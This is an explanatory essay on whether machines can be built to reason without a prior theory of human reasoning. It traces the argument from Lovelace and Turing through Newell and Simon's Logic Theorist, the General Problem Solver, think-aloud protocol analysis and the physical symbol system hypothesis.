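# Must human reasoning be understood before machines can be built to reason? Newell and Simon's programme and the evidence since

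## What does the claim say, and what would count against it?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) build machines to do work that people do by thinking, such as proving theorems, playing chess or diagnosing an illness. Since the 1950s they have disagreed about how much they need to know about human thought to succeed. The prerequisite claim is that builders must understand how humans reason before they can make a machine that reasons. People often associate it with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two American researchers who began writing reasoning programs modelled on human problem solving in 1955.

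In this dispute, reasoning means working from given information, through intermediate steps, to a conclusion that the reasoner did not look up or remember. Understanding reasoning means having a theory of what the steps are and why one follows another. People reason without such a theory, much as they speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar.

William Bray put the claim bluntly in *Man vs. Machine*: "Scientists cannot replicate what they do not completely understand." Bray, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, was writing in the December 2016 issue of *SIGNAL*, the magazine of an association for military communications and intelligence professionals. Early researchers had expected machines with full human abilities before the end of the twentieth century. Bray suggested that none had arrived because scientists might still not understand the mind well enough.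 If so, learning machines would help intelligence analysts but never wholly replace them.

"Replicating" human reasoning can mean building a machine that does the same job, or one that does it in the same way. Bray connected the two meanings with the premise that fully automating intelligence analysis requires an AI indistinguishable from the human mind. Someone who rejects that premise can agree that nobody will copy the mind without understanding it, and still expect a machine to do the analyst's work.

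### Four versions

The necessity version of the claim is that no reasoning machine can be built without a prior theory of human reasoning. A single reasoning machine whose builders had no such theory when they built it would refute this. A theory worked out later by studying the machine would not change that, because the claim is that the theory must come first. Defenders could then dispute whether the machine really reasons. They may fairly demand that it solve problems it has never met, so that it cannot rely on memory. But if they also demand that it solve them as a person would, they are defending a different claim.

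The ceiling version says that machines can reason only as far as the theory of human reasoning extends, so a partial theory yields a partial reasoner, and better machines have to wait for better psychology. This is the stronger of the two claims. It implies necessity, because with no theory machines could not reason at all, but necessity could be true without it if builders needed a theory to get started and the machine then outgrew it. Good evidence against the ceiling version would be a machine that solves problems no existing theory explains how people solve, or a long run of improvement in machines to which the psychology of reasoning contributed nothing new. A machine that beats every person would not be enough, since a program might do that by applying well-understood human methods a million times faster.

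The strategy version is the advice that studying people is the best route to a reasoning machine, though not the only one. Rosenbloom, Lebiere and Laird (2022) take this position in *Thinking About Thinking*. They wrote that anyone building an artificial mind needs "to start with a model of cognition", which sounds like a claim of necessity, but they went on to call it "conceivable" that a fundamentally different approach would work. They recommend studying people because humans are the one system already proven capable of general intelligence. No single machine could refute this advice. That would take a series of comparisons in which methods that ignored people did as well or better on the same problems, with similar effort and computing power.

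The likeness version is the most modest. It says that builders need a theory of human reasoning only if they want a machine that reasons as people do. A chess program that wins by inhuman means is not evidence against this version, and neither is a high test score. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, made the general point that solving a problem does not show how a system solved it. Refuting the likeness version would therefore require a machine whose internal workings or pattern of errors show that it takes the steps a person takes, and whose builders did not know those steps.

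In principle, there is at least one way to get such a machine. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out what he called the emulation argument, which holds that the brain is a machine, that people will in time be able to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the result would be AI. He based the second premise on physics, arguing that if engineers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as they like, they can simulate anything that consists of them. An engineer who copied a brain this way would need a great deal of neuroscience, but would not need to know how the copied person gets from premises to conclusions. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so the argument shows at most that this is possible. If someone did it, that would refute both the likeness version and the claim of necessity.

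Writers confuse these versions partly because of how the field once defined its job. According to *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025), traditional AI took its goal of reproducing human cognition from the cognitive science of its day. By that definition, a machine that reasoned in some other way would not count as a success, so likeness and necessity become hard to tell apart. Researchers can also use knowledge of people to decide what to test in finished systems. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) draws on psychology and neuroscience for its list of capabilities to test. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with the full breadth of human abilities, but the paper's framework leaves room for machines with cognitive processes that humans lack.

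### The argument in steps

The case for the prerequisite claim usually goes unstated. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. A machine does only what its builders tell it to do.
2. To tell a machine how to reason, the builders must know how reasoning works.
3. The only reasoning that anyone knows well is human reasoning.
4. So the builders must understand how humans reason before they can make a machine that reasons.

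The first step goes back to Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that the engine could not come up with ideas of its own: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Later writers have drawn more from that sentence than her notes support. She also pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had yet worked out, provided somebody knew the series of operations. The builder therefore had to know the procedure but not the result. As a possible use, she mentioned calculating the motion of the moon, because the engine could remove errors of computation and published calculations of some 295 coefficients agreed exactly in only 101 cases.

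A century later, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered the same sentence by writing that machines surprised him all the time. He thought that people who found this impossible were making a mistake common among philosophers and mathematicians, who assumed that a mind aware of a fact is at once aware of all its consequences. His reply refutes the idea that a machine can never produce anything its builders do not already know, but it leaves open whether they must know the method.

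Writers usually trace the second step to the document that launched AI as a field, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). The proposal rests on the conjecture that people can, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. If that is right, a precise description is enough to build such a machine, but it doesn't follow that one is required.

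The four proposers did lean towards description in practice. They thought the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs" that made full use of existing computers, which suggests that somebody has to write the intelligence down. But they also listed other routes. One was to find out how a set of artificial neurons might arrange itself, or be arranged, to form concepts. Another was to try every possible answer in order until one passed a mechanical test. They rightly called that inefficient, but it requires no knowledge of how a person would find the answer.

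There are two objections to the third step. The first is that human reasoning is not the only kind people have studied. Logic describes which conclusions follow from which premises, whoever draws them, so a builder can start from logic without doing any psychology. But Turing saw that the rules of logic permit a very large number of valid next steps at each stage of a proof, and that the choice among them separates "a brilliant and a footling reasoner". Logic does not determine that choice. Human problem solvers make it somehow, and the hope of learning how was a good reason to study them.

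It is also not obvious that anyone understands human reasoning well, familiar as it is. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* acknowledges that many debates within the science of human cognition remain unsettled. Turing gave a reason to expect slow progress from watching behaviour alone. He had written a small program, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anybody to learn enough from its replies to predict the answer to a number they had not tried. A person is much more complicated than that program. If the third step fails in this way while the first two hold, the result is Bray's pessimistic conclusion that builders need a theory they do not have and will have to wait for it.

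### Evolution, flight and the child machine

Critics of the claim have a few standard replies, which predate most of the evidence from actual machines and differ in what they can prove.

Evolution produced human reasoning without understanding it. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examined arguments that Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec had based on this fact. Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, that if evolution can do this then people can probably produce human-level AI, and that they therefore probably will. One of Shulman and Bostrom's two main worries was a selection effect. Any creature able to ask how easily intelligence evolves will find that it evolved on its own planet, even if that happens on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so the fact that it evolved here is poor evidence that it evolves easily.

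Shulman and Bostrom's second worry was the computing power required. To repeat evolution by brute force, engineers would have to simulate about 10²⁵ neurons through a billion years. Doing so in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, against 10¹⁶ for the fastest supercomputer of the time. Shortcuts might reduce the requirement by five orders of magnitude or by twenty-five, and Shulman and Bostrom found no basis for choosing between these figures. They still thought that the argument survived in a weakened form. A review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), agrees that the selection effect complicates the inference and points to octopuses, crows and elephants, whose intelligence-related traits are evidence free of this bias.

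Both worries are about how hard it is to make a reasoner, whereas the prerequisite claim is about whether someone must understand reasoning first. A single counterexample settles that question, even a lucky one, so evolution proves that reasoning can arise without anyone having understood it. It does not prove that human engineers can do the same within their budgets and lifetimes, and Shulman and Bostrom noted that the argument does not show which path engineers will take. A defender of necessity can still say that engineers cannot wait a billion years and that a theory is their only practical alternative.

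Flight is the more popular comparison. Moravec used it to argue for feasibility: birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people achieved it. Others use it against the idea that machines must copy nature, since an airliner has neither feathers nor flapping wings. They are right about that, and the example counts against the view that a machine must follow human steps to reason at all. But the builders of aircraft knew something about how flight works. The Wright brothers measured the lift of small model wings in a wind tunnel in 1901, two years before their first powered flight. They needed some aerodynamics, which applies to birds and aeroplanes alike. The matching requirement for AI would be some general theory of reasoning. The analogy gives no reason to think that this theory must be about people, or that builders can do without one.

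Turing's own proposal goes further, because it offers a way to build a reasoner without a description of human reasoning. He had estimated that writing a program to imitate an adult mind might take sixty people fifty years, and he wanted a faster method. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. The builder would try one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a way to fix it.

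Part of the education would work by reward and punishment. The machine would be designed so that it was less likely to repeat whatever came shortly before a punishment signal, and more likely to repeat whatever led up to a reward. Turing knew that a pupil taught only in this way could receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so he wanted to add instruction in some language. He wrote that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", whereas in ordinary computing the aim is to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. He thought Lovelace's dictum looked strange given the teacher's ignorance.

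The child machine shows that the first step of the argument is ambiguous. A learning machine follows its builders' instructions, but those instructions specify how it should change in response to experience and need not contain a method of reasoning. In 1950 this was only a plan, so it could not refute the necessity version. Turing had taught one such machine "a few things", but by methods too unorthodox for him to count the experiment a success. He was also guessing that a child's brain contains little mechanism and many blank sheets. If it contains a lot of mechanism, the machine's builders must supply that mechanism or find a procedure that will discover it.

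### Written and trained systems

The difference between telling a machine how to reason and training it until it does matters for all the later evidence. In a hand-written chess program, somebody decided how to weigh a lost bishop against an exposed king, and a reader can find that decision in the code. The first two steps of the argument fit such programs well.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Engineers usually start with random weights. They feed in an example, measure the error in the output, and change every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, a weight w becomes w − η(∂E/∂w), where E is the error, ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes, and η is a small step size. They repeat this procedure,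 called gradient descent, over enormous numbers of examples. Engineers write the procedure, but the procedure sets the final weights, and working out from those weights how the network gets its answers is a separate and difficult branch of research.

A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to answer questions and solve problems. Given "all whales are mammals, and all mammals are", it computes a probability for each possible continuation, and training raises the probability of the one the author wrote. Its builders don't have to give it rules of inference or a theory of human reasoning, but they do give it many examples of human reasoning, because the people who wrote its vast training text were often reasoning as they wrote.

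Roitblat listed what people and machines each contribute to present-day models. He put seventeen entries on the human side, from the training data and the number of layers to the wording of the user's request, and only one on the machine's side, the adjustment of parameters, such as weights, through gradient descent. He concluded that people do the hard part. He may be right, but most of the entries are matters of engineering and experiment, and none of them is an account of how people reason. The closest are the choice of problems and the human feedback on answers, which draw on somebody's sense of what good reasoning looks like. A teacher has that sense too, and can mark a proof correct without knowing how the student found it.

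## How did Newell and Simon turn human thinking into programs?

Newell and Simon wanted their programs to solve problems by the steps people take, and they checked the programs against people. This approach is called cognitive simulation. They worked with Cliff Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that did much of its work for the US Air Force. Newell was also at RAND, and Simon was a professor at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh.

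In its mature form, their method was a cycle:

1. Give a person a problem and record what they say while they solve it. The transcript is called a think-aloud protocol.
2. Infer from the transcript what the person knew at each moment and what they did next.
3. Write a program that takes those steps.
4. Run the program on the same problem and compare its trace, a printed record of its goals and operations, with the transcript.
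5. Change the program where the two differ, and run it again.

*Human Problem Solving*, a 1971 article that Simon and Newell based on the last chapter of their book of the same name, described a longer version with eleven steps. They admitted that fifteen years of hindsight had made it look neater than it was. They also said the programmer should leave out anything that people are known to be incapable of, such as very rapid arithmetic. A programmer who only wanted answers would have had no reason to give up that speed, which is a computer's main advantage.

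Inferring the steps takes the most judgement. A student who says "it looks like Rule 7 would apply here" names an operation but does not explain what suggested it. Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, described an attempt to automate this work. Their program, PAS-I, took a person's words and produced a description of how their knowledge of the problem changed.

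### The Logic Theorist

The group's first reasoning program, the Logic Theorist, did not come out of this cycle. The group designed it to prove theorems in the simplest part of formal logic, which deals with statements joined by words such as "or", "not" and "implies". The theorems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. Newell and Simon (1956) described the program in *The Logic Theory Machine*, dated 12 July.

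A proof in this system is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom, a theorem already proved, or a statement that follows from earlier ones by a rule. As Turing had noted, the rules leave open which legal step to take. A program could in principle generate every legal sequence until one ended in the right theorem. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) estimated that the best exhaustive method they had devised would need hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. They were comparing the Logic Theorist with a method of their own, and the logician Hao Wang soon wrote a prover that was much faster than either.

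The Logic Theorist used heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing a solution. The most important was to work backwards from the theorem. The program had four methods for doing this and tried them in a fixed order.

In substitution, the program looks for a known theorem that becomes the desired one when other expressions replace its variables. For example, to prove "r implies (r or r)" from the axiom "p implies (q or p)", the program compares the first variable in each expression. The comparison shows that r must replace p, so the program never has to try another replacement for p.

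Detachment uses the rule that if A and "A implies B" are both true, then B is true. To prove B, the program searches for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tries to prove A.

Chaining links two implications. To prove "a implies c" from "a implies b", the program tries to prove "b implies c". If it has "b implies c" instead, it tries to prove "a implies b".

Newell and colleagues illustrated the methods with the theorem "p implies p". The program first tried substitution and found no suitable theorem. It then tried detachment and found that "p implies (p implies p)" was available, which left it with the problem of proving p. This was impossible, because p stands for any statement and some statements are false. Finally, it tried chaining. It already had "p implies (p or p)", so it only needed "(p or p) implies p", which was an axiom.

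The program also tried only those theorems on its list that resembled the problem. It described each theorem by the number of levels in the expression, the number of different variables and the number of places for them on each side, and it attempted a substitution only when this description matched the problem's. About one theorem in ten passed this test. Even for its harder proofs, the program typically explored only about fifty branches. Simon and Newell wrote that finding the same proofs by brute force would have meant examining a number of possibilities hundreds or thousands of digits long.

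The group ran the program on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer, which performed about 15,000 operations per second. They gave it the axioms and then the first 52 theorems of the second chapter of *Principia*, in the book's order. Once it had proved a theorem, it could use that theorem in later proofs. It proved 38 of the 52. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes.

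The order made a large difference. With all the earlier theorems in memory, the program proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds and in one step. When the experimenters erased those theorems and left only the axioms, it failed. When they gave back one earlier theorem, 2.03, as a hint, it found a three-step proof in fifteen minutes. More knowledge could also slow it down. It took 45 minutes to prove Theorem 2.48 with all the earlier theorems available, because it tried so many that did not lead to a proof, but only about 15 minutes with the axioms and one well-chosen theorem.

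### What should a theory of problem solving explain?

In their 1958 paper in *Psychological Review*, Newell and colleagues used the Logic Theorist to argue for a new kind of psychological theory. They thought such a theory should predict how well a person will do on a task, and identify the processes the person uses and the mechanisms that carry them out. It should also account for side effects such as sudden insight, and for what happens when the task or the person changes. It should explain how people learn to solve problems and what they acquire by learning.

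Newell and colleagues proposed that a program can be a theory of this kind. It consists of memories that hold symbols, a set of elementary operations on those symbols, and exact rules for combining the operations. Together these determine exactly what the system will do. They compared a program to the differential equations that describe an electrical circuit. They used the computer to work out what the theory predicts, and did not claim that a brain resembles one. They pointed out that people could have written such programs even if computers had never existed.

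Newell and Simon acknowledged that the Logic Theorist was an imperfect example. They had believed that a workable program would need many of the processes that people use, but they had not fitted the program to human data, and they had chosen its elementary operations partly for convenience. They did not expect the details to match, and existing data on human problem solving were too coarse to test them, so they looked for general similarities.

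Newell and colleagues found several similarities between the program's behaviour and people's. The program did better when easier theorems came first, and a hint could help it solve a problem it had previously failed to solve. It also showed what psychologists call "set", a readiness to respond in a particular way. For instance, while looking for a substitution, it overlooked theorems that would have been useful for detachment. It spent about twenty seconds describing the axioms before attempting its first proof, which they likened to a person preparing for the signal in a reaction-time experiment. They also argued that the old dispute between insight and trial and error was confused, because a search guided by the structure of the problem involves both.

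These similarities are weak evidence that people use the same processes. Newell and colleagues found it hard to see how they could have avoided the effects of set, since any search has to examine some possibilities before others. Any program that saves its results will also perform differently depending on the order of its problems. By 1971 Simon and Newell were describing the evidence that the Logic Theorist explained human processes as "slender", and they wrote that its processes had differed in important ways from those of people working on similar problems.

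The program was better evidence for the more basic claim that a machine can solve problems by manipulating symbols. Many people at the time regarded problem solving as almost magical, but the program found proofs using only the ability to read, write, store, erase and compare symbols. Newell and Simon (1976) later generalised this idea as the physical symbol system hypothesis.

### The General Problem Solver

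The group developed its next program, the General Problem Solver, in 1957, and Newell and Simon (1958), in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, described it in a paper dated 30 December 1958. This time they had two aims, to find mechanisms that work for many kinds of problem and to explain how people solve them. The program's main heuristic was means-ends analysis, which chooses the next step by finding a difference between the present state and the goal and applying an operation that reduces it. As an algorithm, it goes like this:

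1. Compare the present state with the goal. If they are identical, stop.
2. Otherwise, pick a difference between them.
3. Look up an operation that reduces that kind of difference.
4. If the operation applies to the present state, carry it out and start again from the result.
5. If it does not apply, set a subgoal of changing the present state until it does, and work on that subgoal in the same way.

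People often do this. Someone who needs to be in another city notices that the difference is distance, thinks of the train, finds that it leaves from a station across town, and makes getting to the station a subgoal.

Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, worked through a logic problem in which the program had to turn R·(~P⊃Q) into (Q∨P)·R. The dot means "and", ~ means "not", ⊃ means "implies" and ∨ means "or". If R stands for "it is raining", P for "the pump works" and Q for "the cellar floods", the first expression reads "it is raining, and if the pump does not work, the cellar floods". The second reads "the cellar floods or the pump works, and it is raining". The program needed three operations:

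| Present expression | Difference from (Q∨P)·R | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R·(~P⊃Q) | R is on the wrong side | A·B becomes B·A | (~P⊃Q)·R |
| (~P⊃Q)·R | The left part has ⊃ where the goal has ∨ | A⊃B becomes ~A∨B | (P∨Q)·R |
| (P∨Q)·R | P and Q are in the wrong order | A∨B becomes B∨A | (Q∨P)·R |

The first row shows how the program chose an operation. It first compared the two whole expressions. Both had "and" as their main connective, neither had a "not" in front of the whole expression, and each contained P, Q and R once. But R was on the left in one and on the right in the other, so the program recorded a difference in position and created the subgoal of reducing it.

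The program then consulted its table of connections, where the programmers had listed the operations likely to reduce each kind of difference. There it found Rule 1, which swaps the two sides of an expression and has one form for "or" and another for "and". It rejected the "or" form because the expression's main connective was "and", and accepted the other. To apply the rule, it matched R·(~P⊃Q) against A·B, so that A stood for R and B for ~P⊃Q, and then wrote the two parts in reverse order. Before going on, it checked that it had not already produced the resulting expression.

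With R in place, the whole expressions agreed at the top level, so the program compared their left parts and found "implies" where it needed "or". It ranked this difference as smaller than the first, which counted as progress. The table led it to Rule 6, which turns ~P⊃Q into ~~P∨Q. This simplifies to P∨Q because the two negations cancel. Swapping P and Q then solved the problem. The program had created ten goals, and everything it tried had worked.

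*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, a reference page about the program, reproduces a longer, sixteen-goal trace of the same problem from the 1972 book. In this trace, the program first tried to remove the ⊃ with Rule 5, which converts between "and" and "or", but that rule did not fit an expression containing "implies". To make it fit, the program would have had to reduce a difference no easier than the one it was already working on, so it rejected the subgoal and turned to Rule 6. Without this check, the program could have gone on creating subgoals that brought it no nearer to a solution.

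### Comparing the trace with a transcript

In *GPS*, Newell and Simon (1961) compared their program with one engineering student. He had to turn (R⊃~P)·(~R⊃Q) into ~(~Q·P), using the same rules as the program, and to think aloud as he worked. They then checked his words against the program's trace to see whether the same goals and rules appeared in the same order.

For a while the two agreed closely. Both began with Rule 8, which allows one half of an "and" expression to stand alone, but gave it up because the goal contains P and Q, and keeping only one half would have lost one of them. Both then turned to Rule 6 to remove the ⊃ signs so that they could use Rule 7.

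At that point, the student applied Rule 6 to both halves of the expression together, whereas the program dealt with one half and then the other. The student later said he should have used the rule only on the left half. The program could not look back at a move and judge it a mistake, so nothing in its trace corresponded to that remark.

One student's work on one problem is a very small sample. The group later studied other people and other tasks, but they usually analysed people one at a time. In 1967, for example, Newell published a study of one person, Subject 3, solving one arithmetic puzzle. This fits their idea of a theory, in which a program describes one person in one kind of situation and the general laws are what many such programs have in common. It also means that the close matches come from a few individuals, so they cannot show how common each way of solving a problem is.

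The programmers also revised the program when its behaviour didn't match people's. In one puzzle, a party of missionaries and cannibals has to cross a river in a small boat, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Newell reported that people working on it with physical pieces often remembered only the starting position, the current one and the one just before. In the logic task, earlier results stayed on a blackboard, and people went back to them. He therefore wrote a new top-level routine that made the program work only from the current position in this puzzle. People also tended to check only some of the places where the cannibals might outnumber the missionaries, and so made illegal moves. Newell made it possible to give the program the same incomplete checks.

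Matching errors like these is good evidence that a program reasons as the person did, because it could solve the puzzle without making them. But once programmers have changed a program to reproduce an error, they have to test it by checking whether it also predicts what another person does, or what the same person does on a new problem.

### Human Problem Solving

Newell and Simon's book *Human Problem Solving* (1972) brought together about fifteen years of this work, including detailed studies of people playing chess, proving theorems in logic and solving puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Its main addition was an account of what the solvers had in common, which Simon and Newell summarised in their article.

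According to Newell and Simon's account, a person solving a hard but well-structured problem does one thing at a time. Short-term memory holds only about seven symbols. Long-term memory is practically unlimited, but storing a new symbol there takes five or ten seconds. These estimates came mostly from simpler memory experiments.

The book also distinguished the task from the problem space, the set of possible situations in which a particular person searches for the answer. A problem space can be enormous, perhaps 10¹²⁰ positions for chess, while a person thinking aloud visits about ten states of knowledge a minute. At that speed, a space with a few thousand states is effectively infinite, so people have to search very selectively. Even small spaces are difficult to search. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, players move a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disc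 on a smaller one. With five discs, the puzzle has only 243 arrangements, but most people find it very hard.

One of the letter puzzles was DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, with the hint that D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits to the other nine letters, and someone trying five a minute would need more than a month to test them all. Many people solve it in ten minutes or less by working on whichever column has the fewest unknowns. In the right-hand column, 5 + 5 gives 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. Further left, O + E can only give O if E is 0 or 9, and T is already 0, so E is 9. People who solve the puzzle find the digits in roughly the same order, starting with T, E and R.

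Simon and Newell treated this shared order as evidence that people work serially with a small short-term memory. The order is consistent with that, but the puzzle largely dictates it, and a machine with an excellent memory would follow it too if it began with the most constrained column. Simon and Newell recognised the general difficulty that people adapt to the task, so their behaviour reveals a great deal about the task and only a little about the system doing the thinking.

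Chess was a better test for them. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that chess players follow one line of play to a position they can judge, return to the starting position, and then follow another. A program can search more efficiently by keeping a list of all the promising positions and always continuing from the best one. A chess program called MATER did this, but the people Simon and Newell studied did not. A small short-term memory explains the difference, while the rules of chess do not, because people would need a lot of time to memorise the positions on the list.

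Means-ends analysis had been at the centre of the theory for a decade, but the wider range of data also led Simon and Newell to regard it, by 1970, as one special case of a more general process. In that process, people use whatever information they can extract from a problem to decide where to look next.

### Does a matching trace show how a person thinks?

In 1958, Newell and colleagues addressed the main objection, which they stated as "similarity of function does not imply similarity of process". They replied that a set of mechanisms known to be sufficient for the job is strong evidence for a theory, especially when no competing theory has such mechanisms. That was reasonable while they had no serious competitor, but every new program that proves the same theorems in a different way weakens the argument.

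A step-by-step trace is better evidence than a correct answer, because a rival explanation has to reproduce all the steps. But it is not conclusive. A transcript contains a remark every few seconds, whereas Simon and Newell estimated that each elementary process of thought takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so many different sequences of these processes could produce the same remarks.

Another objection is that the remarks may be wrong. Psychologists had distrusted introspection since the early twentieth century, when laboratories that relied on it could not agree on their findings. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often cannot say what caused their own behaviour. They cited an older experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to swing one like a pendulum. When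 people were stuck, Maier brushed against a cord as if by accident and set it moving. Many then solved the problem quickly, but most of them did not mention the hint when he asked how they got the idea.

Newell and colleagues also anticipated part of this criticism. They distinguished thinking aloud from theorising about one's own thoughts, and argued that thinking aloud is behaviour, like circling an answer on a test. A researcher can use it as data without believing the speaker's account of how their mind works.

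The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson and Simon developed this into a full reply in a 1980 paper, *Verbal Reports as Data*, and a 1984 book, *Protocol Analysis*. They argued that people can report accurately on information while it is in short-term memory, so the accuracy of a report depends on when and how the researcher asks. Reports are most trustworthy when people simply say what is going through their minds during the task, or immediately after a short one. Putting thoughts into words may slow people down, but it should not change the order of their thoughts. Asking them to explain or justify what they are doing can change it, because they have to think about things they would otherwise have ignored. If the researcher asks much later, or asks about causes they were never aware of, they are likely to make up a plausible answer. Most of Nisbett and Wilson's examples were of this sort.

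The reply is convincing for slow, deliberate work such as the logic problems, where people talk about the rules and expressions in front of them. But by the same account, when a person recognises something at once, no intermediate steps pass through short-term memory, so there is nothing to report. A chess master who immediately sees a strong move can name the move but can't say how he or she saw it. This is a serious gap for anyone who hopes to build a reasoning machine from a description of human reasoning, because the transcript will leave out whatever the expert does fastest.

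### What the General Problem Solver could not do

The program was general in that its core contained nothing about logic or any other subject. The core dealt with objects, differences and operations in the abstract. Everything else came from what Newell called a task environment, which a programmer had to write for each kind of problem. In the 1963 version, the core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory and the logic environment another 2,100. The only other environment Newell had finished was for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle.

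Newell described what it would take to add a new subject to the program, such as trigonometric identities like sin²x + cos²x = 1. He concluded that trigonometry would need eleven of the eighteen items on the list for logic. Somebody would have to write one routine to convert formulas into the program's internal format and another to print them, list the permitted operations, and draw up a table showing which operations reduce which differences. Simplifying expressions, such as turning x + x into 2x, would need separate code, which had taken about 200 instructions in an earlier version. The program could not handle sums with an arbitrary number of terms, so Newell left them out.

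He had chosen trigonometry because its similarity to logic made it "almost guaranteed to be easy". Chess or an assortment of puzzles would have been much harder to describe in a form the program could use. Whoever wrote the description also needed an intimate knowledge of the program's internal conventions.

Means-ends analysis could start only after a person had done much of the thinking. Someone had to supply a goal precise enough to compare with the present state, a list of the differences that mattered, and a table matching those differences to operations. Logic problems come with exact goals and rules, and a programmer can work out the differences and the table. For a task such as writing a persuasive letter, nobody can list all the differences between a draft and a good letter, or all the operations that would remove them. This is why the program could handle only well-defined problems,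 and a faster computer would not have helped.

Critics said much the same about the psychological theory. It explained how people search a problem space, but not how they come up with one. Simon and Newell accepted this and gave an example of how much the choice of problem space can matter. A tennis club holding a knockout tournament with 109 players wants to know the fewest matches it needs. Searching through the possible pairings would be hopeless, but someone who notices that each match eliminates one player, and that 108 players must be eliminated, can see without searching that the answer is 108. The General Problem Solver had no mechanism for switching from the first way of looking at the problem to the second.

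Some critics said that the real problem solving is over once a person has found the right problem space. Simon and Newell rightly replied that searching the space also takes real work. Otherwise a person's second chess problem or letter puzzle would be trivial, and their subjects did not find it so. They admitted that they had only fragmentary, conjectural answers about where problem spaces come from, and that nobody had yet observed a person constructing one.

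Tom Williams, one of their doctoral students, wrote a program that read simplified instructions for a card or board game and then played it legally, though not necessarily well. Another student, Donald Williams, wrote one that used worked examples from aptitude tests to construct its own procedures for taking such tests. Simon and Newell presented these programs as possible theories of how people do these tasks, without evidence that people do them that way. According to the National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997), Newell focused increasingly in the following decades on the limitations and inflexibility that had kept the early programs from becoming a general theory of the mind.

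## Did Newell and Simon think understanding had to come first?

Newell and Simon studied human thinking closely, but their main statements do not say that everyone building reasoning machines must do the same, and some of what they wrote contradicts that idea. Of their statements, the physical symbol system hypothesis sounds most like such a requirement, because it contains the word "necessary". It comes from *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), their Turing Award lecture.

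A physical symbol system is a machine that contains symbols and works on them over time. A symbol is a physical pattern, such as an arrangement of charges in a computer's memory. Symbols combine into structures called expressions, and the system has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. In the General Problem Solver, for instance, R·(~P⊃Q) was an expression, and swapping its two sides was a process that produced a new one.

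Such a system must also be capable of designation and interpretation. An expression designates something if having the expression allows the system to act on that thing, or to behave in ways that depend on it. An entry in a chess program's memory designates a knight if the program's moves depend on where the knight is. Interpretation means carrying out a process that an expression designates. Newell and Simon's other requirements include that expressions last until they are changed or deleted, and that the system can hold practically any number of them. They pointed out that an ordinary general-purpose computer closely resembles such a system.

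Newell and Simon hypothesised that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent ...". They used "general intelligent action" to mean behaviour with the same scope as human behaviour, suited to the system's goals and surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. "Sufficient" means that any physical symbol system can become intelligent in this sense if it is large enough and has the right organisation. "Necessary" means that any system with general intelligence "will prove upon analysis to be a physical symbol system".

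The requirement therefore applies to the intelligent system, not to its builder's knowledge. Fire needs oxygen, but people made fires for many thousands of years before anyone knew that. Newell and Simon's chief example of an intelligent symbol system was humans, who evolved without anyone having a theory of reasoning.

Newell and Simon compared the hypothesis with the germ theory of disease. A doctor who accepts germ theory knows what kind of cause to look for, but still has to find out which germ causes which disease. Similarly, a programmer who accepted the hypothesis knew what kind of machine to build, but still had to find out how to organise it, and studying people was one way to do that.

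### Do language models refute the hypothesis?

A language model looks like a counterexample, because it computes with weights and other numbers instead of expressions that its programmers defined. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, listed some thirty disputes that had shaped the field. One was over whether to describe intelligent systems in terms of symbols or continuous variables. He put statistical systems and networks of excitation and inhibition on the continuous side, and modern neural networks belong there too.

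Newell and Simon said that their hypothesis went far beyond the idea that a universal computer can carry out any specified computation. They meant that the intelligent system is itself organised around symbols. So it isn't enough to defend the hypothesis by pointing out that language models run on digital computers, which are symbol systems. A defender has to find symbols at the level where the model reasons.

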